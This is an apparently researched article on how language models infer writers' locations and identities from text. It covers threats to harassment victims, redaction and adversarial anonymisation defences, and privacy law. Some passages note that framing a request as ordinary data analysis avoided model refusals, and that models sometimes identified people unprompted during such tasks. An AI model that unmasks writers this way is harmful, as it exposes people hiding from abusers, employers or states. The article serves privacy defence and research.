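An abusive former partner knows the writer's name, age, job and habits of speech. They may recognise the writer's account from a single anecdote, much as David Kaczynski recognised his brother's ideas in the Unabomber manifesto. If the writer has fled, the new city may be the only fact the former partner lacks. If the writer is a nurse and the city has two hospitals, the former partner can wait outside each one. The size of the anonymity set doesn't matter in this case because the former partner already knows who the writer is.

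A harasser usually starts with an account and no name. They must infer a city from the posts and then use it to identify the writer, and either step can fail. But they may not care much which of several critics they expose, so they can try many accounts and pursue the easiest.

An employer who wants to know which member of staff wrote an anonymous review starts with a list of suspects, much like the police in the ransom case. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, 60 of them in Leeds. If the review complains about parking near the Leeds office, the employer can rule out 1,940 people. If it also suggests that the writer is a woman in a particular one of five equal-sized departments, about six people are left. The manager can work this out without a language model and may know all six.

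Advertisers and data brokers, companies that trade in personal data, often have people's home addresses already. A city inferred from text is useful to them because it helps connect a pseudonymous account to an existing customer record. At the prices Lermen and colleagues paid, searching for the owners of 100,000 accounts would cost $100,000 to $400,000. That may deter an advertiser for now, though the price of a single search wouldn't deter a stalker looking for one person.

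A state that wants to find a critic can combine the text with population registers, phone records and data it demands from the platform. It also doesn't need to narrow the set to one person, because police can question all 13, search their phones and frighten the 12 who didn't write the text.

Most of these harms are projections. Lermen and colleagues write that governments could unmask dissidents and that companies could link forum posts to customer profiles, but they don't describe cases where either happened. Most of the documented cases involve more than indirect cues in text. In 2019, police in Tokyo arrested a man accused of assaulting a pop singer near her home. He had reportedly identified her railway station from its reflection in her eyes in a selfie.

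The closest well-known example involving text is from 2006, when the internet company AOL published millions of searches with numbers in place of users' names. Reporters from the New York Times traced one number to a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. She had searched for landscapers in Lilburn and for several people who shared her surname. Location was a central clue to her identity, but she had typed both the town and the surname.

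Ko and colleagues returned to the AOL data with a modern agent. They used a model to exclude histories in which people had searched for their own names, then chose 40 that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests. For 10 of these, the agent proposed an identity that the researchers could confirm from public records. Because they had picked promising histories out of about 1.6 million, the result doesn't show how many AOL users an agent could identify. Identifying someone also links them to any searches they made about illness, debt or divorce.

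None of these cases shows a stalker, employer or state finding a victim from indirect cues in text alone. That isn't strong evidence of safety, because someone whose former partner turns up at the door seldom learns which post revealed their town.

### When the guess points to the wrong person

A wrong guess can hurt somebody who has never used the forum, just as Donald Foster's mistake in the anthrax case hurt an innocent scientist.

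Models often propose the wrong name unless someone filters their answers. In the six strongest set-ups with web search that Wen and Li tested, 18% to 45% of the proposed names were right. Among the names the models gave with high confidence, 89% to 97% were right. A careful user who kept only those names would discard most of the wrong ones, but an angry user may publish the first plausible suggestion. Even among 1,000 high-confidence names, 30 to 110 would be wrong.

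In some of Wen and Li's tests, the model gave a different answer even though the right person appeared in the search results. In 81.6% of those cases, it named a specific wrong person. Wen and Li withheld their matches from the real interviews partly because some might implicate people who had never taken part.

A guessed location can make a wrong name more convincing. If a guesser infers that a writer is a woman in her forties who manages projects in Leeds, and searches for people who match, every candidate will fit that description. The fit therefore doesn't confirm that any one of them is the writer. Only a detail the guesser didn't use in the search can distinguish her from the other candidates.

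### What a chatbot can infer about its user

People tell chatbots things they wouldn't post on a forum, and even a chatbot that isn't meant to profile anyone can lead them to reveal more. In an example from Ko and colleagues, a user mentions knee pain, the chatbot asks how the injury happened, and the user answers with the time, the place and the activity.

In July 2026 the New York Times columnist Brian X. Chen published four prompts that people can use to find out what Gemini and ChatGPT have inferred about them. The Star also ran the column, as *4 prompts that can tell you what chatbots really know about you* (2026). According to Il Foglio's *The AI knows who you are* (2026), the chatbots inferred traits including age, income and neighbourhood from everyday questions about topics such as cooling bread, repairing a wall and choosing a child seat.

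That list is striking, but it doesn't show that a model deduced the neighbourhood from how someone asks about bread. A chatbot may have an approximate location from the IP address, and over several months a user may well have asked for a nearby plumber or pasted in a letter with an address on it. To separate these explanations, someone would have to give the same text to a model without account history or network data.

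TechRadar's *I tried Proton's AI Paper Trail tool* describes a similar exercise from September 2026. The journalist uploaded her exported ChatGPT history to a free tool from Proton, a company that sells privacy software. The tool rated her "easy" to profile and estimated her value to advertisers at a four-figure dollar sum. Proton has a commercial interest in alarming results, and one journalist's history is weak evidence about other people's. But the exercise shows that a file most users can download in a few minutes is enough to build a detailed profile.

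The company that runs a chatbot may learn little from guessing where a user lives, since it often already has a billing address. Stanford University (2025) reported that companies with many products, such as Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, routinely merge chats with what they know from searches, purchases and social media. Other people who see the chats probably pose the larger risk to location privacy.

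*Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) examined the websites of 42 chatbot platforms and recorded what they sent to outside trackers. Trackers received conversation titles from 21 platforms and users' prompts word for word from nine. Many platforms also sent email addresses, which would let a tracking company attach a title like "School places in Stockport" to a particular person. Researchers have measured this sharing, unlike most of the harms in the previous section, but not what the trackers did with the data.

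Others are much closer to the user. A controlling partner who picks up an unlocked phone can type the same four prompts as a newspaper reader and, within a minute, get a summary of months of conversations. In *How to find out what the chatbot knows about you*, an article in the Israeli newspaper Globes, Trabelsi (2026) mentions a case in which conversations with Gemini helped to reveal where two people were, although they may simply have told Gemini where they were going.

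A stored guess can also influence later answers. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026) argues that whether a company trains its models on prompts now matters less than whether the prompts shape the system's understanding of the user. Many services let people view and delete these memories, and some offer temporary chats that leave none. But if a user deletes the memory "lives in Leeds" and keeps asking about Leeds bus times, the model can infer the city again.

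### Different answers for different dialects

A model can also treat a writer differently without naming a place. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave language models short texts in African American English and in standard American English and asked about the people who wrote them. No text mentioned race. The models tended to match the writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical murder cases where the only evidence was a one-sentence statement from the defendant, they chose the death penalty for about 28% of defendants who used African American English and 23% of those who used standard American English.

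African American English indicates a writer's community better than their location, but regional varieties have a similar problem. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024), Fleisig, Smith and colleagues wrote to OpenAI's models in ten kinds of English, including Scottish, Irish, Indian, Nigerian and Singaporean English, and had native speakers rate the replies. The raters found more stereotyping, condescension and signs of misunderstanding in replies to the other varieties than in replies to standard American and British English.

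Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect may have changed. The first also found that training with human feedback had made the models' open statements about Black people more positive but left the prejudice about dialect in place. A company that tests only its model's statements about Glasgow could therefore miss prejudice in the model's responses to someone who writes like a Glaswegian.

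This kind of harm can happen without a stalker, even if the guessed location is wrong. A job applicant from Lagos who now lives in London may get a worse assessment because of a phrase learned in childhood, and would have no reason to suspect it.

### Uses that help people

Some people want to be found. During a flood, someone may post that the water has reached the stairs behind the old cinema but have no time to give an address. Software that can locate the cinema could help rescuers send a boat. A wrong guess wastes time that rescuers may not have, so a model's guess is most useful for deciding which messages a person should read first.

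Criminal investigators do need to identify an individual, as in the ransom note case. The same technique can help find someone who has written about suicide on a forum without saying where they are. It can also show that an account whose owner claims to be an Ohio voter uses spellings and prices from somewhere else, although a recent immigrant's account might look the same.

Researchers can map dialects, study diets and survey how a heatwave affects different regions without identifying anyone. They need to know how many people in a county use a word or complain of the heat, and can then discard the account names. The privacy risk comes mainly from the files they keep. A table that lists a probable home city beside each username would give a harasser the first 10.7 bits of the information needed to identify each person.

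## Removing location clues from text

A researcher who wants to share a file of posts can remove the usernames, but the text still contains location clues. The usual next step is redaction, which means deleting or masking words that a tool recognises as identifying details, such as names, places and dates. Redaction can mask the city in "I live in Melbourne", but it misses a complaint about waiting to make a hook turn, a driving manoeuvre associated with Melbourne, because the complaint doesn't name a place.

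### What redaction leaves behind

In a 2023 study, Staab and colleagues had GPT-4 guess Reddit users' locations from their comments, before and after running the comments through a commercial redaction tool from Microsoft. On aggressive settings, the tool put asterisks in place of every location, address, organisation, event, date, age, number and currency it detected, along with people's names and even words like "husband". GPT-4 named the right location for about 86% of writers before redaction and about 55% after.

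The table covers the five traits the tool could handle (location, place of birth, age, occupation and income). Level 1 cases were the easiest for a human reader and level 5 the hardest.

| Level | Labels | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 187 | 85.0% | 43.9% | 41.1 |
| 2 | 174 | 78.2% | 59.2% | 19.0 |
| 3 | 95 | 77.9% | 64.2% | 13.6 |
| 4 | 38 | 84.2% | 52.6% | 31.6 |
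| 5 | 13 | 69.2% | 61.5% | 7.7 |

At level 1 the answer is often in a single name, and once the tool masks that name there may be little else to go on. At levels 2 and 3 more of the evidence is in ordinary words, which the tool leaves alone. Level 4 doesn't fit this pattern because many of its cases also depend on one name, such as that of a local event, and the tool is good at finding names. The fall at level 5 is only one label out of 13, so support for this explanation comes mainly from the first three levels.

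The cases that were easiest for GPT-4 before redaction became the hardest after it. Redaction therefore helps people who name their city more than people who already avoid naming it.

In a sample comment in *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026), the writer has heard about a "cheeky taniwha" bothering boaters "out on oriental bay". A tool might mask Oriental Bay, which is in Wellington, although the lower-case spelling makes it easier to miss. It would probably leave in "taniwha", a water creature from Māori tradition, and that word would still suggest New Zealand.

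Newer tools have much the same weakness. Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RAT-Bench*, tested 12 of them on synthetic texts about people whose details came from American census data. They counted a person as re-identified if the details that GPT-4.1 could still infer probably fitted fewer than five people in the country. When the texts only implied those details, GPT-4.1 could re-identify 32% of people before any tool was used and 28%, on average, afterwards. When the details were stated plainly, the free tool Presidio left 48% of people re-identifiable in English, but 88% in Spanish and 86% in Chinese. *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (2026), which extends the benchmark to Malaysia, also argues for judging tools by whether an attacker can still identify someone rather than by how many words they remove.

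### Rewriting until the guess fails

If a language model can find the clues that a redaction tool misses, it can also help to remove them. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, turned this idea into a method called adversarial anonymisation. It repeats a short loop:

1. A model reads the text and tries to infer the writer's location, giving its reasons.
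2. The reasons pick out the revealing words.
3. A second model, or the same one with different instructions, removes those words or makes them vaguer.
4. The first model tries again, seeing only the new version.

The loop ends when the first model can no longer infer the location, or after a set number of rounds.

Take an invented sentence by someone in Middlesbrough: "My brother gave me a croggy to fetch a parmo and we got soaked." A croggy is a ride on somebody else's bicycle, a word from Teesside and parts of Yorkshire and the East Midlands. With the settings from the 2023 study, a redaction tool might well mask "brother" and leave both clues in place. Adversarial anonymisation could go like this:

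| Round | Text | Likely guess | Revealing words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | My brother gave me a croggy to fetch a parmo and we got soaked. | Middlesbrough | "parmo" |
| 2 | My brother gave me a croggy to fetch a takeaway and we got soaked. | Northern England or the East Midlands | "croggy" |
| 3 | My brother gave me a lift on his bike to fetch a takeaway and we got soaked. | Britain | "lift", "takeaway" |
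| 4 | My brother took me on his bike to get some food and we got soaked. | None | None |

The parmo is almost enough for the first guess on its own, and the weaker clues matter only once it is gone. This is one reason to repeat the guess after every edit. Staab and colleagues found that two rounds of rewriting by GPT-4 with this feedback protected writers better than five rounds without it.

The writer could also stop before the fourth version. Middlesbrough has about 150,000 people and the United Kingdom about 69 million, so going from the first guess to the third makes the anonymity set about 460 times as large. In the terms of the previous section, the guesser loses almost nine bits of information. The fourth version hides the country as well, but it is so general that it would be useless in a thread about the best parmo in town.

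### How much location survives

The 2024 study tested the method on 426 of the real Reddit profiles, using GPT-4 both to rewrite the text and to infer the location. The table shows how often GPT-4 could still infer the location when the correct answer was a country, a state or a city.

| Version of the text | Country | State | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction tool | 59.2% | 14.3% | 24.6% |
| One round of rewriting | 61.8% | 9.5% | 6.8% |
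| Two rounds | 46.1% | 0% | 4.1% |
| Three rounds | 46.1% | 0% | 1.3% |

Rewriting the text eliminated almost all correct guesses of the city, but fewer of the country. So many ordinary things point to a country, from spelling to school terms, that a light rewrite will probably miss some of them. Some of the remaining correct guesses may not depend on clues at all, since "the United States" is a decent guess for an English-language Reddit user. Staab and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 sometimes guessed other traits correctly from a stereotype after the evidence had been removed. A correct guess of the country narrows the search much more for someone in Iceland, which has about 400,000 people, than for someone in the United States, which has about 340 million.

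Fifty people also rated redacted and rewritten versions of synthetic texts. On a scale from 0 to 1, rewriting scored higher than redaction on average, both for preserving meaning (0.73 versus 0.47) and for readability (0.89 versus 0.38). The meaning score fell with each round of rewriting, from 0.79 after the first to 0.67 after the third.

Later defences try to keep more of the meaning or to work without a large model. Three of them illustrate the main approaches.

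*You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first uses a model to infer what a message is for. The system then keeps the details needed for that purpose and removes or generalises the rest. If someone asked for a plumber in Leeds, it would presumably keep "Leeds" and remove the name of their street.

*Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (2025) describes SEAL, a small model trained on records of larger models inferring personal details from text, rewriting it and checking the result. SEAL can do all three steps on the writer's computer. In *GRASP*, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026) added a training stage in which the small model tries several rewrites of each text, and training favours those that keep the meaning but leave an attacker unsure of the personal details.

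The next table shows how accurately the attacker inferred location in two of these studies. The numbers in brackets are a language model's scores, out of 100, for how well the text kept its meaning. Shen and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2 for their main tests, and Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh used GLM-5 as the attacker.

| Version of the text | Shen and colleagues | Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh |
|---|---|---|
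| Original | 59% | 89% |
| Redaction tool | 10% (79) | 80% (90) |
| Adversarial anonymisation | 16% (83) | 22–23% (68–81) |
| SEAL | not tested | 20% (45–57) |
| The study's own method | 10% (96) | 21% (36–48) |

Redaction looks very effective in one column and nearly useless in the other, although both studies used Microsoft's tool. The studies differed in both their attackers and their texts. The second deliberately used 500 texts that convey personal details through context, which a redaction tool can do little to remove. Low attacker accuracy after redaction may therefore mean only that the test texts were full of place names.

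The second column also shows that the small models hid location about as well as the large ones but lost much more of the text's meaning. The small models were built to hide eight traits at once, and they outperformed the large ones mostly on traits such as age, sex and education. A writer who wants to hide only their location loses a lot of meaning to hide these other traits too, but the text never leaves their computer.

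The third approach targets the guesser's reasoning more directly. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, measure which words get the most attention from a model just before it guesses, then give the rewriter those words and the model's reasoning. Accuracy on location fell from 74% to 7%, but the attacker was Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, a weak model from 2023. Stronger attackers did better. Across all eight traits, GPT-4o was right 71% of the time on the original comments and 34% after this method, compared with 42% after ordinary adversarial anonymisation. The rewritten text's combined score for meaning, readability and freedom from invented content was 81% or 87%, depending on which model did the rewriting.

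Yan and colleagues also tried leaving the text unchanged and adding a string of characters to the end, chosen by trial and error to make a model begin its answer with a refusal. This cut the same Llama model's accuracy on location to zero. I expect the method to be fragile, because anyone can delete the string before running the model. It also does nothing to stop a human reader. Finding the string requires access to a model's internal probabilities, which companies such as OpenAI and Google don't fully provide.

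Hiding a writer's location doesn't necessarily hide their identity. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) tested anonymisation methods on 53 real interviews that a web-searching model had already traced to an individual or a small group. Three newer attackers could still identify the speaker in 26 to 40 of the interviews after redaction, and in 10 to 12 after adversarial anonymisation. In the researchers' own method, a model first uses web searches to find identifying details in the interview beyond the usual eight traits. The method then masks the risky phrases, writes several sets of replacements and picks the set that reveals least. This left 0 to 7 interviews identifiable and preserved 72% to 76% of the useful information.

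Krčo and colleagues likewise found that adversarial anonymisation works better with an exact list of the traits to hide. When texts only implied personal details, it cut the share of re-identifiable people from 32% to 18% with that list, but only to 26% with a generic one.

These privacy figures mean little without a measure of how much of the text remains. *GuardianAgent* (2026) ran adversarial anonymisation on a very small model and found that the method scored well on privacy partly because it returned empty or placeholder texts. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh had to set a minimum length in training to rule out the same shortcut.

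### What a rewrite costs

The most obvious drawback of removing location clues is the loss of the writer's voice. A forum would be duller if everyone wrote that they "got some food" instead of naming the regional dish. Some messages also need a location to be useful, such as a request for a dentist recommendation.

Clues also add up across posts. Suppose every comment has gone through the loop, and someone in the right town is still 1.5 times as likely to have written each one as someone elsewhere. That is too weak for anyone to notice in a single comment. If 20 such comments were independent, their combined likelihood ratio would be 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. If 1 in 1,000 of the forum's writers lived in that town, the probability that this writer lives there would rise from 0.1% to about 77%. Real clues from one account overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but checking comments one at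 a time can miss the combined effect. It is safer to run the final check on the account's whole history.

Future attackers may also find clues that today's models miss. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh saw this on a small scale when training their model. When they penalised it only if the practice attacker guessed correctly, it learned to keep the revealing detail and reword it just enough to cause a wrong guess, but a stronger attacker recovered the detail. On the harder texts, that attacker inferred 43% of all traits, compared with 38% when training penalised any confident guess. Removing a clue is therefore safer than disguising it. Staab and colleagues say their method offers no guarantee against a more capable attacker or one with background knowledge.

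A writer who uses a cloud service to remove location clues has to send it the original text, clues included. That may be acceptable to someone hiding from a former partner, but not to someone hiding from a government that could demand the company's records. Open models avoid this problem because they can run on the writer's own computer. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters nearly matched GPT-4 as an anonymiser in 2024, but it needs an expensive machine. The model that Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh trained has only 8 billion parameters, and took about 14 seconds for a full round, compared with 3 to 6 seconds for the cloud services.

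Money is a smaller obstacle. In 2024, a round with GPT-4 cost less than 3.5 cents per comment. The real Reddit users in Du and colleagues' study had written an average of 857 posts and comments. At that price, three rounds on a history of that length would cost less than $90.

### What writers can do for themselves

Writers can generalise location clues by hand, for example by typing "a takeaway" instead of "a parmo" before posting, so that nobody else ever has a copy of the original. The replacement should be an ordinary phrase, because "a local dish" hides the name but still shows that the dish is regional and invites readers to ask which one it is. Writers will miss the clues they don't recognise, so it would help to have a model on their own device guess the location from the draft first.

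A false clue may be too weak to outweigh the real ones. Suppose an account's posts make Leeds 200 times as likely as Bristol, and the writer adds a remark about a Bristol café that is 20 times as likely to come from someone in Bristol as from someone in Leeds. The odds still favour Leeds by 10 to 1. Enough planted remarks would make Bristol the likelier city, but posts with many clues to both cities would look like those of someone who had moved, and a careful guesser would investigate both. An invented identity may also fit a real person. If the writer claims to be a nurse in a small town, an angry reader could go looking for a nurse there.

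Standardising dialect removes only some of the evidence. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh tested Dipper, a model that paraphrases text without trying to anonymise it, and on the harder texts it reduced the accuracy of location guesses only from 89% to 76%. A paraphrase may remove the dialect word "croggy" but is likely to keep a mention of the parmo, because the food is part of what the text says. Standard English spelling also varies between countries, so it can still suggest which one a writer is from. For someone who has moved, standardising mostly hides where they grew up, which may not be the place they want to protect.

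Splitting posts across accounts limits how many clues each one contains. A person could discuss local news under one name and their job under another. This works only while nobody links the two, and Lermen and colleagues advise platforms to assume that pseudonymous accounts can be linked at scale. Their film test results also suggest keeping the subjects strictly apart.

Changing the writing style may also help. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) reports a targeted test in which an AI agent tried to match texts to their authors. The agent's score fell from 0.83 to 0.76 after simple paraphrasing, and to 0.56 when the rewriter could use the agent's own explanation of what had revealed the author. Rewriting every post on two accounts this way would take a lot of discipline.

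Deleting old posts is worth doing, but it doesn't remove them from archives that people have already downloaded. Staab and colleagues, for example, took the comments for their 2023 study from Pushshift, a public archive of Reddit. Deletion still protects against someone who just opens the profile, which is probably how many harassers and former partners would start. Editing an old post adds another risk, because anyone with an earlier copy can compare the two versions and see which words the writer wanted to hide.

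Of these precautions, omitting or generalising a clue before posting seems best for most people. It is free, doesn't require keeping up a deception, and keeps the original detail out of archives.

### When the rewriting model adds a location

The company running a chatbot can add the user's location to the instructions that the model receives. Col and Chan reported in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models* (June 2026) that models given this information insert it into answers where it is irrelevant. When a user supposedly in Kiribati asked for a metaphor about time, one model began, "Time is a tide in Kiribati".

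They put 100 open-ended requests to five models, none of which had anything to do with geography, and repeated them for 193 countries. Some runs gave the country in a short user profile above the request, some gave it in the system's instructions, and some did both. With no location supplied, at most 0.04% of answers mentioned the country. These are the rates when the models did have it:

| Model | Profile | Instructions | Both |
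|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.3% | 21.6% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.2% | 12.5% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 14.1% | 6.7% | 21.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.0% | 3.8% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5-nano | 9.3% | 12.2% | 10.3% |

The system's instructions also told the model to "avoid being generic", which could easily encourage local details and may have raised the figures in the last two columns. But the count relied mainly on exact matches with geographic names, so it would have missed a regional idiom or a British spelling.

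Replacing the country with the word "Unknown" didn't fully solve the problem. For Llama, the rate was still between 0.5% and 2.9%, and some answers treated "Unknown" as a real place. Leaving the field out is therefore better than filling it with "Unknown".

A chatbot might add location clues to a text while helping to anonymise it, but this is an inference, because Col and Chan did not test rewriting. The risk is probably lower than in their tests, since a model has an original to follow when it rewrites a text but not when it writes a metaphor about time. Still, a model that knows its user is in Australia might replace "parmo" with "parma", a common Australian word for a chicken parmigiana, and the result would look natural. This would leave a writer in Melbourne who wants to hide their location worse off than if they had not used the model. A writer can reduce the risk by using a model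 with no access to their profile or location, and by checking the new version for clues that weren't in the old one.

### Refusals by AI companies

A company could also protect writers by having its models refuse to guess where they live. In 2023, models rarely refused. Staab and colleagues found that models from Meta and OpenAI refused 0% of their requests, Anthropic's 2.8% and Google's 10.7%. Many of Google's refusals involved comments on sensitive subjects such as domestic violence, so a different safety filter may have caused them.

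More recent results on refusals are inconsistent. Krčo and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as their attacker partly because GPT-5 "often refuses" to guess a person's traits. Yet GPT-5 located most of the invented people in Du and colleagues' test, so it can't have refused many of those requests. Li and colleagues saw no refusals from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4-mini or Gemini 3 Flash, even though they asked the models to identify real interviewees.

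The wording of the request probably explains some of this. In tests by Ko and colleagues, when the request named a target, GPT-5 refused a quarter of the cases based on places and times, while Claude 4.5 refused almost none. No model refused when the task looked like ordinary data analysis, although the models sometimes identified people while doing it. An instruction to respect privacy reduced these identifications but also made the models worse at the legitimate part of the task.

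Models can't easily refuse reliably because harmless requests look much the same. Lermen and colleagues point out that they built their own system largely from steps such as summarising a profile, which people ask for every day. They suggest that companies could also monitor how customers use their models. A ban in a company's usage policy is hard to enforce for the same reason, since the company must first recognise the practice.

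Adversarial anonymisation begins by asking a model to infer the author's location from a text. A model that refused every such request could not help people check their own posts for location clues.

*Sanitize Your Responses* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that corrects a model's answer as it is being written instead of refusing the request. A small classifier reads the model's internal activity as it produces each word or part of a word. If signs of a privacy violation persist over several steps, the system interrupts the answer and has the model revise it. This could let a model discuss a text while leaving out the writer's probable address, but the classifier would still have to distinguish a stalker from an author checking a draft. The system also protects people only when the company runs the model, since someone who downloads an open model can leave the classifier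 out.

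## What the law and company rules cover

Most rules on location privacy concern data that a phone, car or app collects. Guessing where a writer lives from their published complaint about hook turns uses no such data. European and Australian privacy law can still cover the guess, but much of American privacy law probably doesn't.

### When a guess counts as personal data in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to personal data, which it defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their "location or movements". Neither definition requires the information to come from a device.

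A username may be enough to make a writer identifiable. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators, published its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* in July 2026. Under the guidelines, identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a given context, in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. One example is an advertising company that receives pseudonyms instead of names, but uses them to follow people across websites and choose their adverts. Someone who stores "probably Leeds" beside a username is in much the same position. The guidelines also note that a description such as "the one with the northern accent" could identify a person.

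Facts without a username can be personal data too, if somebody could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use. Which means are reasonably likely depends partly on time, cost and available technology. Lermen and colleagues' agent named most of the Hacker News users in their test for $1 to $4 per attempt, so it is becoming harder to argue that identifying a writer takes disproportionate effort.

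In case C-413/23 P, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, considered written comments that an EU agency had collected from former shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank. The agency had passed some of the comments, without names, to the consultancy Deloitte. According to the court's *Press Release No 107/25* (2025), personal opinions are "necessarily closely linked" to the person who holds them, so the comments related to the people who wrote them. But the court also held that pseudonymised data isn't always personal data for everyone. Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*, calls this a relative approach, because the same file can be personal data for one holder and not for another. The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*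 notes that the regulation defines personal data exactly as the GDPR does.

The relative approach probably helps a forum scraper less than it helped Deloitte, which didn't have the key that linked the comments to names. A forum username is public, and anyone can use it to find everything else the person has posted there.

A wrong guess can also be personal data. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about an exam script, the Court of Justice held that personal data includes opinions and assessments about a person. If a company lists a writer in Leeds as living in Bristol, the writer can demand a correction, and the company may have breached its duty to keep data accurate.

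The GDPR gives special protection to certain kinds of data, such as health, religion, ethnic origin and sexual orientation, but location isn't one of them. However, a location, or the clues to it, can reveal information that is specially protected. Case C-184/20 (2022) concerned a Lithuanian law that required the head of a publicly funded organisation to declare private interests, including a partner's name, for publication online. The Court of Justice held that the special protection extends to data that reveals sexual orientation indirectly, as a partner's name can. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court added that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct.

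By the same reasoning, a profiler who uses a mention of Maghrib to record that a writer is "in Qatar, probably Muslim" is processing data about religion. It is less clear whether recording only "in Qatar" would count, because if a hint of someone's religion were enough, a great many addresses would have special protection.

### Scraping public posts

Under the GDPR, anyone who collects personal data needs a legal basis, even if the data is public. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), also a draft, explain how this applies to private organisations that gather training data. They don't deal specifically with scraping to locate people, but the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that parts of them would also apply to scraping for other purposes, such as marketing.

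Consent rarely works as a legal basis for scraping, because scrapers usually have no contact with the people who wrote the posts, and posting publicly doesn't count as consent. Most private scrapers therefore rely on "legitimate interest". This basis applies only if the scraper has a lawful and clearly defined interest, the processing is necessary for that interest, and the rights and interests of the people concerned don't outweigh it.

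The EDPB's guidelines make the third condition hard to meet for someone who infers locations. The EDPB gives location data as an example of highly private information, and it warns that people may censor themselves if an AI model, especially one with web search, could identify them as the writers of anonymous posts.

Scrapers must also tell people how they are using their data, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. In one of the EDPB's examples, a developer collects up to 20 years of posts by thousands or millions of people, without names or contact details, and a public notice with other safeguards is enough. In another, a developer collects two years of discussion from a closed group of 5,000 people, along with their email addresses, and must inform each of them.

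### A proposal to narrow the definition

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Information would no longer count as personal data for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. A company that held only usernames and guessed cities might then have argued that it could not identify anyone, so the GDPR did not apply to it.

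In a joint statement, the board and the watchdog for EU institutions urged lawmakers to reject the change because it would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). The member states' governments settled their negotiating position in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that it keeps the existing definition. Members of the European Parliament had proposed more than 1,000 amendments on privacy, according to noyb's *Ranking*, but the Parliament had not yet agreed its own position, so the existing definition still applies.

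Another part of the governments' position could matter more to anyone who uses a language model to infer locations. According to noyb's *AI*, an article by a privacy campaign group, the draft would presume that companies have an overriding legitimate interest when they process personal data "in the context of AI". White describes the same provisions more neutrally, as clarifications of the legal basis that keep appropriate safeguards. The draft refers to people's existing right to object, but that right is little use to writers who don't know that a company has guessed where they live.

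### Inferences and precise geolocation in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law. Among state laws, California's Consumer Privacy Act is especially relevant because its definition of personal information includes inferences a business draws to create a profile of someone. The California Attorney General's *Opinion No. 20-303* (2022) gives "homeowner" and "likely voter" as examples and mentions social network posts as a possible source. Californians who ask what a business knows about them are entitled to see these inferences. According to the National Law Review, the business can still keep its trade secrets, so a person might learn that a company has inferred they live in Fresno but not how.

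It is unclear whether this right covers an inference from a public post. The law firm WilmerHale (2022) reads the opinion as covering only inferences from what the law counts as personal information. When the Attorney General wrote the opinion, the exclusion for public information covered government records. Since 2023, it has also covered information that a business reasonably believes the consumer has lawfully made public, which describes most forum posts. A business could argue that a guess based only on such posts is excluded too. The writer could reply that they made a remark about traffic public but never published their home city.

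California gives extra protection to "precise geolocation", but the definition doesn't cover a guess from text. The data must come from a device and place someone within a circle with a radius of 1,850 feet (564 m), or about one square kilometre. A guess of "Cleveland", which covers about 200 square kilometres, is far too broad. A writer who mentions hearing the stadium from their kitchen may reveal a small enough area, but the guess still wouldn't come from a device.

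Virginia and several other states define precise geolocation data as information derived from "technology", such as GPS, that locates a person within a radius of 1,750 feet. A lawyer could argue that a language model is a technology, so its guess at someone's street would count. But these laws also exclude much of what people make public themselves. Maryland and Oregon ban the sale of precise geolocation data, though their definitions also depend on technology and distance.

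Federal enforcement has concentrated on phones as well. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, took action against the location-data brokers X-Mode, InMarket, Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla. In the Gravy Analytics case, the FTC objected to the sale of inferences about people's health, politics and religion that the company had drawn from their movements. Text geolocation works in the opposite direction, inferring people's location from what they write.

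### Australia's definition

Australia's Privacy Act covers guesses more directly, because its definition of personal information includes an opinion about a reasonably identifiable person "whether the information or opinion is true or not". A company's guess that the hook-turn commuter lived in Melbourne would count as personal information even if they lived in Brisbane, provided they were reasonably identifiable. The national regulator's 2024 guidance on AI also treats inferring personal information as a way of collecting it, so the rules on collection apply to the guess as well as to the original posts.

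But the Act has large gaps. It generally exempts businesses with an annual turnover of A$3 million or less unless they trade in personal information, and it doesn't cover individuals acting in a private capacity.

### Stalking and doxxing laws

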